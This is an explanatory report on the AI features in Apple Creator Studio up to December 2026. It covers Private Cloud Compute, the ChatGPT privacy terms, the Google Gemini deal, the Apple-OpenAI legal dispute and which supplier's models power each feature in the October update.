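# OpenAI models in Apple Creator Studio: the October 2026 update

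## Apple's creative apps, its own AI models and its link with OpenAI up to 2025

On 27 October 2026 Apple announced an update to Apple Creator Studio, its subscription to a set of apps for video, music, images and office documents. The update would add an AI assistant to Logic Pro, Keynote, Pages and Numbers, using both Apple's own models and models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Apple Creator Studio erhält AI-Assistenten und MotionVFX-Inhalte* (Rechsteiner, 2026) noted that the assistants would start in beta and in US English only. Apple released the update in stages in November, and *Apple Creator Studio gets major AI upgrade with many new tools* (Hardy, 2026) reported new tools for Final Cut Pro, Logic Pro and Pixelmator Pro on 18 November.

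Apple makes its own AI models and advertises them largely on privacy, but it has also had an arrangement to use OpenAI's models since June 2024, well before the Apple Creator Studio subscription existed.

### The apps before the subscription

Final Cut Pro is a video editor for cutting footage along a timeline and adding titles, effects and sound. Logic Pro is for recording, arranging and mixing music. Pixelmator Pro is for editing photographs and building graphics out of layers. The other three are office programs. Keynote is for slide presentations, Pages is for text documents and Numbers is for spreadsheets.

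Apple sold the two groups differently. The professional Mac apps required a one-time payment, and iDrop News' *Apple's Creator Studio Just Got Its First Big Tune-Up* gives Pixelmator Pro's old price as $50. When Apple (2026) introduced the subscription in January 2026, it continued to sell the apps outright, at $299.99 for Final Cut Pro, $199.99 for Logic Pro and $49.99 for Pixelmator Pro. Two companion apps, Motion for animated graphics and Compressor for preparing finished video for distribution, were $49.99 each. A third, MainStage, which turns a Mac into an instrument or guitar rig for the stage, was $29.99. All six together cost just under $680. Pixelmator Pro had no iPad version until the subscription launched.

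Keynote, Pages and Numbers came free with every new iPhone, iPad and Mac. They are still free, though some newer features require the subscription.

### Where a request goes

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound in response to a prompt. Developers train it by running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output resembles the examples. Each use of the trained model, called inference, also requires computation. Larger models can handle harder requests, but they need more memory and computing power than a phone or laptop has.

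Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for its own generative models and the features that use them. Apple announced it on 10 June 2024 (Apple, 2024) and released the first features on 28 October. They were free but required an iPhone 15 Pro, or an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later. Two of the features work in Apple's office apps. Writing Tools proofreads, rewrites and summarises text almost anywhere a user can type, including in Pages. Image Playground makes pictures from a description and is available in Keynote, Pages and its own app.

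Suppose that someone has written a job application letter in Pages and wants the grammar checked. Three different computers might do the work.

The first is the user's own Mac. The user selects the letter and chooses Proofread. According to Apple, a model on the Mac then determines whether the Mac can handle the task alone. If it can, an on-device model reads the letter and suggests corrections, with a short explanation of each, and the text need not leave the machine. On-device models work without an internet connection, and they cost nothing per request because the user's hardware does the computing. Apple (2025) promoted this in June 2025, when it let other companies' apps use its on-device language model for free.

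The Mac determines whether it can run a task itself. If the task is too heavy, the Mac uses Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for larger models, and sends only the data that the task needs.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect data that its servers must read in order to process. In *Private Cloud Compute*, published when the company announced the system in 2024, Apple's security engineers explain the problem. A messaging service can keep a message encrypted from sender to recipient because its servers do not need to read it, but a model cannot proofread a letter without reading it. The server must therefore hold the letter in readable form, at least briefly, and the design has to prevent anyone from doing anything else with it.

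Apple set itself five requirements:

- The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Technical means enforce this, so that it does not rest on company policy.
- Apple's staff have no privileged way in, even during an outage.
- An attacker cannot go after one chosen person without attacking the system broadly.
- Outside researchers can check the other four, and can check that the software they inspected is the software in use.

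The Mac requests a list of available servers from a load balancer, a machine that distributes work among them, and receives a small selection. The load balancer cannot identify the user, so it cannot steer a particular person's letter to a particular server. The Mac checks the servers' certificates and checks that their software matches an entry in a public log. Then it encrypts the letter so that only those servers can open it. The encrypted letter travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the Mac's internet address from Apple. One of the servers decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the corrections and deletes the letter.

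To guard against mistakes, the servers also have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. They discard the encryption keys to their data storage at every restart, so anything left there by accident becomes unreadable. Apple also promised to publish the software of every production version within 90 days of entering it in the log or once the relevant updates were available, whichever came first.

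The security firm Trail of Bits looked at the design within days of the announcement. Its *PCC* (2024) rated the design far better than many existing ones, with one fair reservation about the promise to retain nothing. Apple could keep that promise if the servers only ran models, but not if it also trained models there, because a trained model's weights carry traces of its training data that remain after the original data is deleted. Apple had not proposed such training. Its description mentioned only inference, which the firm took as a sign that no training was going on.

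In this 2024 design, every server ran on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's processors under the same five requirements, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

The third possibility is another company's servers. If the user asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to get ChatGPT's feedback on the letter, the Mac sends the question and the letter to OpenAI. A model there writes an answer, and Siri displays it. Apple hides the user's IP address from OpenAI, but OpenAI's computers have the letter in readable form, and Private Cloud Compute's safeguards do not cover them.

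An agreement with Apple protects the letter at OpenAI. According to the May 2025 version of Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, if the user has no ChatGPT account, OpenAI must use the request only to answer it, must not train its models on it, and must not store it unless the law requires. These restrictions are substantial, and there is no particular reason to think OpenAI ignores them. But Apple's engineers had complained about this kind of promise in 2024, writing that researchers usually have no way to verify a cloud AI provider's claim not to log data. A user who sends the letter to ChatGPT therefore relies on OpenAI to keep its agreement with Apple, whereas outsiders can inspect the software used in Private Cloud Compute.

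### ChatGPT in Siri and Writing Tools

Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership on 10 June 2024, the same day Apple introduced its own models. ChatGPT would answer questions passed on by Siri, and would write text and generate accompanying images in Writing Tools. The service would use GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024). It was free and didn't require a ChatGPT account, but ChatGPT subscribers could connect their accounts to use their paid features. Apple released the integration on 11 December 2024 with iOS 18.2, iPadOS 18.2 and macOS Sequoia 15.2 (Apple, 2024).

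Apple and OpenAI both said in June 2024 that Siri would ask users before sending any question, document or photo. Under the more detailed terms of May 2025, users still had to agree before their data went to OpenAI, but not always to each request. ChatGPT access was off by default, so nothing could go to OpenAI until the user turned it on. After that, a request that named ChatGPT ("Ask ChatGPT to write a poem") went straight there. For other requests, Siri assessed whether ChatGPT might be useful and, if so, asked permission. Users could turn off a setting called Confirm ChatGPT Requests, which let Siri forward these requests without asking. In Writing Tools, users chose separately whether to use ChatGPT.

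Signing in made a larger difference than any of these settings. The limits on storage and training covered people who used ChatGPT without an account. If users connected an account, OpenAI's ordinary policies and their own account settings applied, and OpenAI could log requests and attachments and use them to improve its models. Whether the job application letter could be used for training therefore depended on whether its author had signed in and on their account settings. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* adds that users also lose the stricter limits if they start a conversation through Apple and continue it in ChatGPT's own app or website, where OpenAI's general privacy policy applies.

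The published terms also became more specific. In June 2024 both companies said that OpenAI would not store requests, but the 2025 terms added an exception for legal obligations. The May 2025 version listed what OpenAI received from people without an account: the request, its attachments and the user's general location. By December 2025, Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* also listed the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple collected the number of requests and their approximate size to run the service and prevent fraud.

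### Xcode and Image Playground in 2025

Apple announced two further uses of ChatGPT on 9 June 2025. One was in Xcode, the program in which developers write apps for Apple's devices. Apple built ChatGPT into Xcode 26 to write code, tests and documentation and to fix errors (Apple, 2025). Developers could start without an account, and they could also connect models from other providers or run one on their own Mac.

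Xcode also required the user's consent. It came with no outside model enabled, and a developer had to enable one before any data left the Mac. According to the February 2026 version of Apple's *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy*, the model may have access to the project's files and source code when the developer makes a request. For a commercial app, that can mean the company's most valuable property. ChatGPT without an account came with the same ban on training and limit on storage as in Siri. With an account, or with another provider, the provider's own policy applied.

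The February 2026 terms also cover coding agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent can access an Xcode project and run code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents read from and act in other programs. Agents that the developer starts inside Xcode receive this access automatically, while those started elsewhere need the developer's permission each time. Apple states that none of the limits on ChatGPT in Xcode apply to OpenAI's own coding agent, so a developer who switched from ChatGPT to that agent lost the protections those limits gave.

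Apple announced Image Playground in 2024 with three styles, animation, illustration and sketch, and the app made every image on the device. In June 2025 Apple announced additional styles produced by ChatGPT, such as oil painting and vector art, and an Any Style option that lets users describe the look they want. For these styles, Image Playground sends the user's description or photo to ChatGPT. Apple said it would share nothing with ChatGPT without the user's permission. It released the new styles on 15 September 2025 with that year's operating systems (Apple, 2025).

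The style a user chose therefore now determined where the picture was made. Apple's model could produce a sketch of a friend on the user's iPad, but an oil painting required sending the description or photo to OpenAI. From 2025, users of Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating small tasks, could explicitly choose whether to send a step to an Apple model on the device, an Apple model on Private Cloud Compute, or ChatGPT.

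Up to this point, OpenAI's models had reached Apple's customers through the operating system and Xcode. People could use them in Pages and Keynote because Writing Tools and Image Playground worked there, as in many other apps. The office apps gained their own paid image tools based on OpenAI's models when the Creator Studio subscription launched in January 2026.

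## January to September 2026: the first OpenAI features in Creator Studio

Apple announced Apple Creator Studio on 13 January 2026 and released it on 28 January for $12.99 a month. Subscribers got Final Cut Pro, Logic Pro and Pixelmator Pro on Mac and iPad, and Motion, Compressor and MainStage on the Mac. They also got extra features in Keynote, Pages and Numbers, and Apple promised to add some to Freeform, its digital whiteboard, later in the year. MacStories' *Creator Studio Review* (2026) noted that the three professional iPad apps, unlike their Mac versions, now came only with the subscription.

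Apple presented the AI in the bundle as help for people who make things. Eddy Cue, its head of internet software and services, spoke of "advanced intelligent tools to augment and accelerate workflows". *Apple Creator Studio Now Shipping* (2026), a round-up of reactions, quotes a fuller account of the bundle that two Apple representatives gave the reviewer Mark Ellis. They said that the package includes both a spreadsheet program and a video editor because musicians now often edit video too, and anyone who runs a creative business also has to manage its finances. Snell, in *Hands on with Apple Creator Studio*, disliked the inclusion of the productivity apps because it added paid extras to free apps and because many people who use Pages don't need Final Cut Pro.

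AppleInsider's reviewer thought Apple had clearly designed the new features to aid creative people, not replace them. That is a fair description of most of the features. Those that find a clip or identify a chord, for example, save editors and musicians some tedious work. But making a picture or drafting a presentation comes closer to doing the creative work itself, and Apple used OpenAI's models mainly for these tasks.

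### Images, slides and presenter notes

Subscribers could generate images inside Keynote, Pages and Numbers. In Keynote, they described the subject and chose an aspect ratio and a style. They could then describe changes to the picture before inserting it. Another command, Generate From Image, altered an existing picture, either the user's own or one from the Content Hub, the subscription's library of stock photos and illustrations. Apple said that these tools used generative models from OpenAI but did not say which ones. Apple offered the tools in addition to Image Playground.

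MacMost's *Using Apple Creator Studio To Build Keynote Presentations*, a video tutorial, shows where this helps. The presenter was preparing slides on ten popular apple varieties. The Content Hub had pictures of apples, but finding all ten varieties in one style would have been hard. The image generator produced the first five as a matching set, each a single apple with no background. The presenter advised checking that a generated Gala looked like a Gala before using it in a serious presentation.

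Other users had less success. When Snell asked for a change to a Content Hub photo, the model also altered other parts of the picture, and the result looked slightly uncanny. MacStories' reviewer could not get image generation to work in the test versions on either Mac or iPad. In *How I Use Apple Creative Studio to Supercharge my Keynote Slides*, a post on an Apple site, the teacher Clark Mayer liked the illustrations for language classes but found that they saved hardly any time compared with assembling clip art.

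The second OpenAI feature drafted a Keynote presentation from an outline. The user picked a theme, chose Generate Slides from Text and filled in two text fields. Keynote then made the slides one after another, with titles, bullet points and presenter notes but no pictures. The user could edit all of it afterwards. Apple labelled the feature a beta. It did not say in its announcement whose model wrote the slides, but the window in Keynote displayed the words "Powered by OpenAI".

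The feature needed an outline with specific content. When MacMost's presenter typed a one-sentence overview and a description of the presentation, Keynote returned a message that it could not generate the slides. Once the presenter supplied a list of apple varieties, Keynote made an opening slide, an agenda and a slide for each variety in the order given. The presenter hadn't known which apples were the most popular, so had to ask another AI tool for the list first.

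Reviewers disagreed about how useful the drafts were. AppleInsider's reviewer pasted in a podcast episode's show notes and after a few minutes had a handful of slides, which the reviewer called "a great jumping-off point". Creative Bloq's *I tried Apple Creator Studio to see if it's worth the subscription* found the slides "bare bones" but a good start. Snell used notes for a talk and got uninspired slides, with errors where the model had misinterpreted the notes, and expected to spend a lot of time fixing them. The developer Steven Troughton-Smith, quoted in Gruber (2026), called one generated slideshow "awful" and complained that it had used 47% of a month's allowance.

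These are only a few tests, and no reviewer compared the same outline in different tools. Even the favourable reviews describe a draft that needs work. The quality probably depended a good deal on the input. Podcast show notes already list topics in order, but a speaker's private notes may make sense only to the speaker.

Keynote could also write presenter notes, which only the speaker sees, for slides the user had made. In its guide to the app, Apple describes them as a bulleted list of key points that draws on the rest of the presentation. Keynote added a reminder to check the notes for accuracy. MacMost's presenter found that they often repeated the slide and only sometimes added anything. Such notes are of little use to speakers who know their subject, though they may help someone presenting a colleague's slides. Creative Bloq's reviewer, who made a basic presentation about dinosaurs,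 was more impressed.

The evidence that OpenAI's models generated these notes is less direct than for the images. In a passage that Gruber quotes, Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica listed the notes among the features that have monthly limits because they rely on external services. Snell reported that most of the new AI features in the office apps used OpenAI. Given these reports and the label on the slide generator, OpenAI's models probably generated the notes too.

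Apple did not name a supplier for some smaller features. Slide Clean Up adjusts a slide's layout, spacing and fonts. In MacMost's test, it moved displaced items back to their places in the template but found nothing to fix in a plainly misaligned diagram. In Numbers, Magic Fill suggests missing table entries based on the pattern of the others, and another tool writes and explains formulas.

### Features that ran on the device

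By contrast, Apple described Final Cut Pro's new AI features, including its search tools, as on-device. Transcript Search turns the speech in the footage into text, and the editor types a phrase to find the moments where someone says it or something related. Visual Search lets the editor search for objects and actions in the picture. According to AppleInsider's review, almost all the AI in the bundle was on-device, except for the generative features in the office apps.

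Because the search runs on the Mac, editors also don't have to upload what may be hours of video. Each request to OpenAI's models costs money, unlike a search on the device, and Snell thought this was a good reason to limit the OpenAI features to subscribers. Apple gave Transcript Search and Visual Search to people who had bought Final Cut Pro outright. But cost can't explain every such decision. Super Resolution, which enlarges and sharpens images, also runs on the device, yet Apple reserved it for subscribers in Keynote, Pages and Numbers.

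The on-device features were not always better either. AppleInsider's reviewer searched hundreds of clips from a trade show and found particular products in seconds. But when Creative Bloq's reviewer searched a video for "keyboard", a word in its transcript, the transcript search returned nothing, although Visual Search found the right pictures. MacStories' reviewer could not get either search to work in the Mac beta.

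Reviewers liked Super Resolution best. Snell praised how Apple had built it into the office apps, and Mayer preferred it to every other feature because it could improve a small picture from the web in seconds, offline. It left some fuzz around lettering.

### Freeform in spring and the June update

Freeform's subscription features arrived in spring with version 26.4 of Apple's operating systems, the minimum version Apple lists for them. The main AI addition was the same image generation that Keynote, Pages and Numbers already had. In January, MacStories had listed it as an OpenAI feature that Freeform would get later.

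A larger update followed on 30 June. Apple (2026) added three AI tools to Final Cut Pro and said that all three ran on the device:

- Generate Captions transcribes the speech in a video and places the subtitles on the timeline at the right moments. At first it worked only in US English.
- Edit Detection takes a finished video and splits it back into its original clips. An editor can then revise it, or cut a short version for social media, without looking for each cut by hand.
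- Auto Mask, for the Mac only, recognises things such as skin, hair, sky and clothing. The editor can then change the colour of the sky, for example, and leave the rest of the picture alone.

The update also added the Content Hub and the new image generator to Pixelmator Pro, which had neither in January. AppleInsider's reviewer had found the missing Content Hub odd in an image editor. Users could now create and edit images in Pixelmator Pro with written descriptions. They could also open a picture from Keynote, Pages or Numbers there, edit it with the full set of tools, and see the changes appear in the original document.

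The new generative feature let users of Pixelmator Pro, Keynote, Pages and Numbers describe a shape, such as an icon for a slide, and receive it as a vector graphic. The app stores a vector graphic as lines and curves instead of a grid of coloured dots, so it stays sharp at any size. Apple planned to bring generated shapes to Freeform with that year's operating systems, iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27.

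Apple was much less clear about which models generated the images and shapes than about the ones in Final Cut Pro. It said only, in a footnote to its announcement, that some AI features of Creator Studio use third-party models. OpenAI had supplied the image generator in the office apps, and Apple described the version in Pixelmator Pro as an expansion of it, so that version very probably used OpenAI's models too. Apple's wording doesn't make clear whose model generated the shapes.

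### Why Apple used both Google and OpenAI

Apple's use of OpenAI in January looked odd because Apple and Google had announced a multi-year collaboration the day before, in a joint statement on 12 January (Google, 2026). Apple would base its next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. It had concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for them. The new models would help run future features, including a more personal Siri due that year. Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute.

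The companies published no price, and Daring Fireball (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Apple declined to comment on the terms. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. According to the passage Gruber (2025) quotes, the model would run on Apple's own servers, summarising information and planning tasks for Siri, and Apple would treat Google as a behind-the-scenes supplier.

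Apple picked Google's technology as the best available, and a day later it announced a product that used models from Google's rival OpenAI. Saleem called this "an aberration" in *Apple Announces The $13-Per-Month 'Creator Studio' Subscription*. Apple gave no reason in either announcement, so the explanations below are partly guesswork.

Timing is the simplest explanation. Apple's agreement with Google covered future models, none of which Apple had released yet. Fortune (2026) inferred from the deal that Apple's own models weren't ready for the new Siri either. OpenAI's models were available, and Apple had been sending some Image Playground requests to ChatGPT since September 2025. Apple could also keep both arrangements, since a spokesperson said the Google deal would not affect the ChatGPT agreement (The Decoder, 2026). Snell wondered whether Apple would move the Creator Studio features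 to Google-supplied models as soon as it could.

PhoneArena, summarising a paywalled report, wrote that OpenAI decided in autumn 2025 against becoming Apple's main AI provider because it wanted to concentrate on a device of its own. The Decoder guessed that Apple may have seen this device, on which OpenAI was working with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, as a threat. Either would help explain why Google got the larger contract, but not why OpenAI got the smaller one. Perhaps the reason was that Keynote displayed OpenAI's name to the user, whereas Google was to stay in the background, but that is speculation. The financial terms might settle the matter, but they are not public. iDrop News' *Apple Creator Studio Has a Bizarre AI Problem* presumed that Apple pays OpenAI for the Creator Studio requests.

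In spring, Lessin, Efrati and Woo reported in *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* that Apple's agreement with Google allowed it to use Gemini for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* explained in March that Apple could therefore turn Google's technology into models small enough for its own devices.

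Apple presented the finished models on 8 June. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) describes the collaboration behind them, and MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) covers a talk in which Apple executives gave journalists the technical details. Two of the five models run on the device. AFM Cloud answers requests on Private Cloud Compute when speed matters, and AFM Cloud Image creates and edits images. The most capable model, AFM Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require it to use other software. It runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres.

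Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple had trained the first four on its own data and refined them with outputs from Gemini. He said AFM Cloud Pro was close in quality to Google's best models. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, stressed that Apple used none of the models Google offers to its own customers.

These models make timing a less convincing explanation. Apple now had an image generator and a large model for complicated tasks, roughly what it had been getting from OpenAI. The image generator also seems to have been good. MacDailyNews' *Apple's new AI-powered Image Playground doesn't suck and actually works!* (2026) reviewed the rebuilt app a week after the announcement, and Apple was advertising photorealistic pictures, which the original three styles could not produce. Yet on 30 June Apple extended the Creator Studio image generator to another app and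 still referred to third-party models.

Older devices may be part of the reason. The new Image Playground came with the 27 operating systems, while the June image features worked on version 26. Moving Creator Studio to Apple's new models at once might have excluded subscribers who had not updated. This too is conjecture, and it becomes less convincing as more people update.

On 14 May, Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside firm on possible legal action, which might begin with a notice alleging breach of contract. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026), OpenAI had expected a more prominent place in Siri and deeper integration across more of Apple's apps, and its executives thought Apple had advertised ChatGPT too little.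 By then, Creator Studio had put OpenAI's models into several more apps, but only for paying subscribers. An OpenAI employee told The Information that the company would prefer not to sue.

Apple sued first, on 10 July. It accused OpenAI of taking confidential hardware information to "jumpstart its hardware efforts", according to Zimmermann's *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (2026). The suit also named two former Apple employees. OpenAI replied that it knew of no evidence that the complaint had merit, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), and the defendants agreed to a forensic inspection. OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of taking secrets itself and of targeting suppliers that work with both companies, as AppleInsider's *OpenAI counter-sues Apple over trade secret theft* (2026) reported.

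Apple's complaint is about hardware, and Apple continued to buy OpenAI's models while suing the company. The suit was still pending on 27 October, when Apple announced the new Creator Studio features reported in *Apple Creator Studio gets powerful new AI features using OpenAI models* (Lovejoy, 2026).

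## 27 October 2026: what Apple announced and whose models it uses

Apple issued its press release on 27 October, the same day it introduced a new iMac and a new 14-inch MacBook Pro. Apple's *Archive* of announcements lists another notice about Creator Studio updates four weeks earlier, on 29 September. Apple used to update these apps slowly. Stout (2026), in *Apple Creator Studio update*, counted this as the fourth update since the January launch and thought Apple had sped up because it now had subscriptions to sell.

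Apple promised the new features for November, free to existing subscribers. MacDailyNews' *Apple Creator Studio adds powerful new AI features* (2026) carries the press release, in which Brent Chiu-Watson of Apple's product marketing called the update the most exciting since the launch. Chiu-Watson began with MotionVFX, a large collection of video effects now built into Final Cut Pro, and ended by predicting that the assistants would "change the game" for how people use and learn the apps.

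News coverage gave OpenAI more prominence. Lovejoy's headline linked the new AI features in general to OpenAI's models, but Apple made the narrower claim that the assistants in Logic Pro, Keynote, Pages and Numbers use models from both companies.

### The new features and their models

In this table, "not stated" means that the feature uses or may use AI, but Apple named no supplier in its description as reported at the time.

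| App | New feature | Release in 2026 | Supplier of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Pro | Intelligent Assistant (Mac, beta) | 5 November | Apple and OpenAI together |
| Logic Pro | Browser that analyses and tags sounds (Mac) | 5 November | Apple alone, on the device |
| Logic Pro | Separation of drum parts | 5 November | Not stated |
| Logic Pro | Splice library and new loops | 5 November | No AI |
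| Keynote, Pages, Numbers | Intelligent Assistant (beta) | 22 October on iPhone and iPad, 18 November on Mac | Apple and OpenAI together |
| Keynote, Pages, Numbers | MCP support (Mac) | 18 November | None: the user connects an outside agent |
| Keynote, Pages, Numbers | Stock video, themes and templates | 18 November | No AI |
| Keynote | Keynote Interchange Format (.keyx) | By 24 October | No AI |
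| Final Cut Pro | Image generation | 18 November | Not stated |
| Final Cut Pro | 23 more transcription languages | 18 November | Apple alone, on the device |
| Final Cut Pro | MotionVFX titles, graphics and transitions (Mac) | 18 November | No AI |
| Final Cut Pro, Motion | MotionVFX tools for tracking and selecting objects (Mac) | 18 November | Not stated |
| Final Cut Pro | Content Hub with stock video | 18 November | No AI |
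| Final Cut Pro, Motion | Editing a project's images in Pixelmator Pro | 18 November | No AI |
| Motion | Image generation | 18 November | Not stated |
| Pixelmator Pro | Generate Fill | 18 November | Not stated |
| Compressor | Encoding of Cinematic mode video from new iPhones | 18 November | No AI |
| Freeform | Text styles and background colours | November | No AI |
| Freeform | Image editing in Pixelmator Pro | Planned for December | No AI |
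| Freeform | Shapes from written descriptions | Planned for December | Not stated |

In a report of 18 November, Hardy names Final Cut Pro, Logic Pro and Pixelmator Pro. In the table, we assume that Apple released the new versions of Motion and Compressor, and the Mac versions of the office apps, on the same day.

Generate Fill, which changes a selected part of a picture to match a written description, is the most important feature without a known supplier. Stout and Voorhees (2026), the latter in *Apple Creator Studio to Add MotionVFX, AI Assistants, and MCP Support*, went through the update app by app and named OpenAI as the supplier for the assistants, but neither named one for Generate Fill. However, Miranda (2026), in *Apple se rinde ante la IA y lanza una gran actualización*, included Pixelmator Pro among the apps that Apple was updating with OpenAI's generative AI.

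Miranda may be right. Pixelmator Pro's existing image generator very probably uses OpenAI's models, and Apple could have used the same supplier for the new tool, Generate Fill. But Apple's own AFM Cloud Image can also edit pictures. Apple named OpenAI for the assistants but not for Generate Fill, which is weak evidence that Generate Fill uses Apple's own model. The evidence is weak because in June Apple mentioned third-party models only in a general footnote.

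It is also unclear whose models generate images in Final Cut Pro and Motion, but OpenAI's seem more likely here. In Final Cut Pro, users describe a picture, make quick edits and adjust its style without leaving the project. Subscribers had been able to do much the same in Keynote with OpenAI's models since January, so Apple probably extended that tool to the two apps, though it has not confirmed this.

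Apple added assistants to Logic Pro and the three office apps, but not to Final Cut Pro. Some readers may have thought otherwise because the Korean headline of 박 (2026), *애플, 창작 앱에 AI 비서 추가…영상·음악·문서 작업 돕는다*, lists video first among the kinds of work the assistants help with. The article itself names the correct apps.

Apple was already using OpenAI's models in the bundle in January, when Malay Mail's *Apple says its new Creator Studio AI won’t train on your work* (2026) reported that they generated images in Keynote. The October update was therefore less of a change of course than Miranda's headline, in which Apple "surrenders" to AI, suggests. In October, OpenAI's models also began powering assistants that take the user's open document into account, including one in Logic Pro, a music app.

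### Which OpenAI model

Neither Apple nor OpenAI appears to have said which OpenAI model the assistants use. Apple also did not name the one used in January's image generator, although OpenAI named GPT-4o as the model for Siri in 2024.

OpenAI offers several models that differ a good deal in ability, speed and cost. Without the model's name, subscribers can't look up its results on published tests or tell whether Apple pays for one of OpenAI's best models or a cheaper one. Since the model runs on a server, Apple could also replace it without updating the app, so a review written in November might not describe the assistant that a subscriber uses in spring.

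Apple's own contribution is also unclear. On 24 October, Bergmann (2026) wrote in *Pages, Keynote und Numbers* that the office assistant was built on Apple Intelligence, and thought it had nothing to do with the new Siri. Three days later Apple mentioned OpenAI's models as well, so Bergmann's description of what the assistant was built on was incomplete. Neither Stout nor Voorhees reports how an assistant divides the work between the two companies' models.

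According to Rechsteiner, the assistants need macOS 27, iOS 27 or iPadOS 27. Apple released its newest models with these systems, so the assistants probably use at least one of those models. The requirement would fit either a small model on the device that interprets the request or a large one on Private Cloud Compute that carries out much of it.

### Video features that don't depend on OpenAI

Apple bought MotionVFX, a Polish company that made add-ons for Final Cut Pro, in March 2026 and has now put its products into the app. Voorhees thought this would add a lot of value, since video creators used to pay for this kind of material separately.

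The collection has thousands of items, many of them ready-made designs such as titles, graphics and transitions between shots. An editor who needs an opening title can pick one, change the words and place it on the timeline without a generative model.

MotionVFX also made tools for working on the footage itself:

- Rotoscoping separates a moving subject from the background. An editor can then place a title behind a dancer, for example, so that the dancer passes in front of the letters.
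- Tracking follows a point through a shot, so that a label added to a moving car stays on the car.
- Colour grading adjusts colour and contrast, often so that shots filmed in different light look as if they belong together.

Motion gets MotionVFX plug-ins for colour grading, one-click object selection and 3D camera tracking. Camera tracking calculates how the camera moved during a shot, so that an object added later appears to stand in the scene. Software companies often use AI for rotoscoping and object selection. Apple may do so here, but this isn't clear from its description, and nothing connects these tools with OpenAI.

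The Content Hub now includes stock video, which is available in Final Cut Pro, Keynote, Pages and Numbers. An editor who needs a shot of a city at night can look for one there instead of filming or generating it. Apple had not said how large the library was when Stout wrote about it.

Apple also added 23 languages to Final Cut Pro's transcription. Automatic captions had started in US English only, so this is a large improvement for editors who work in other languages. Transcript Search and Generate Captions both run on the device, so transcription in the new languages presumably does too, in which case no audio needs to go to OpenAI.

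Some changes only save the editor a few steps. An editor can now open a picture from the timeline in Pixelmator Pro and see the changes appear in the project, as has been possible in the office apps since June. Editors can also detach a clip from the primary storyline, the main sequence of shots in Final Cut Pro, and put it anywhere on the timeline. They have finer control over how an animation speeds up and slows down. Motion gets the same link to Pixelmator Pro, along with a new filter and a demonstration project for learning the app.

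### Music features that don't depend on OpenAI

Logic Pro's assistant is the only new feature in the app that Apple attributes partly to OpenAI. It can set up a vocal track from a written request, among other things. The redesigned Browser on the Mac, which works without the assistant, brings together loops (short recordings that repeat), instruments and effect settings, and adds a library from Splice, which supplies recorded sounds to musicians.

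The Browser relies on what Apple calls music understanding. When a musician adds a sound, a model on the Mac analyses the audio, classifies it and attaches tags. The musician can then search the collection by those tags, or drag in a loop to find other sounds that match it. This should help people who have thousands of files, many with uninformative names. Both Stout and Rechsteiner report that the analysis happens on the device, so musicians don't have to upload their collections.

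Logic Pro's Stem Splitter separates a finished recording into its parts, such as the voice and the drums. It can now also isolate individual drums within the drum part, so a musician can replace one or change its volume. This normally requires the multitracks, the separate studio recordings of each instrument. With the update, a producer who has only the final mix can, for example, turn down a loud cymbal without changing the rest of the kit.

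Apple did not name a supplier for the drum separation model. It said that sound tagging runs on the device but did not say the same about drum separation, so it is unclear where that runs. Nothing indicates that OpenAI is involved in the separation.

The update also includes Voice Memo Studio Sound, which reduces echo and background noise in recordings from supported iPhones. A songwriter can clean up a phone recording of an idea and continue working on it in Logic Pro. Stout doesn't name a supplier for this tool either. Musicians also get a pack of Latin jazz and salsa loops from the producer Sergio George, with George's own piano sound.

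### Release from October to December

Apple released the first assistants before it announced them. On Thursday 22 October it added the beta assistant to Pages, Keynote and Numbers for subscribers, according to AppleInsider's *Intelligent Assistant added to iWork apps for Creative Studio subscribers* (2026). Christoffel (2026) reported the release the same day in *Pages, Keynote, Numbers just added powerful new AI features*. Levytam (2026) specified in *Apple Adds Intelligent Assistant to Pages, Numbers, and Keynote* that it was for iPhone and iPad.

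Five days later Apple presented these assistants as part of an update due in November. That date most likely applied to the whole update, including the Mac versions of the office apps. Rechsteiner noted that Apple had given no exact day.

Logic Pro followed on 5 November. That evening TecStudio's *Apple Creator Studio libera atualizações com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported that Apple was releasing the updates it had announced in October, including MotionVFX in Final Cut Pro. TecStudio probably misunderstood the Logic Pro release, because on 18 November Hardy reported the tools for Final Cut Pro and Pixelmator Pro as new.

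Subscribers can check the version number to see whether they have the current apps. Apple lists version 13.0 of Final Cut Pro and Logic Pro for the Mac, 5.0 of Pixelmator Pro, 7.0 of Motion and 16.0 of Keynote, Pages and Numbers.

Freeform is due to get its AI feature last. In November it gained text styles that users can apply across several boards and a choice of background colours. For December, Apple planned to let users generate editable shapes from a description and edit a board's images in Pixelmator Pro. Shape generation was originally due with iOS 27. Apple gave no exact date in December, so neither addition was late as of 5 December.

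## 5 November 2026: the assistant in Logic Pro

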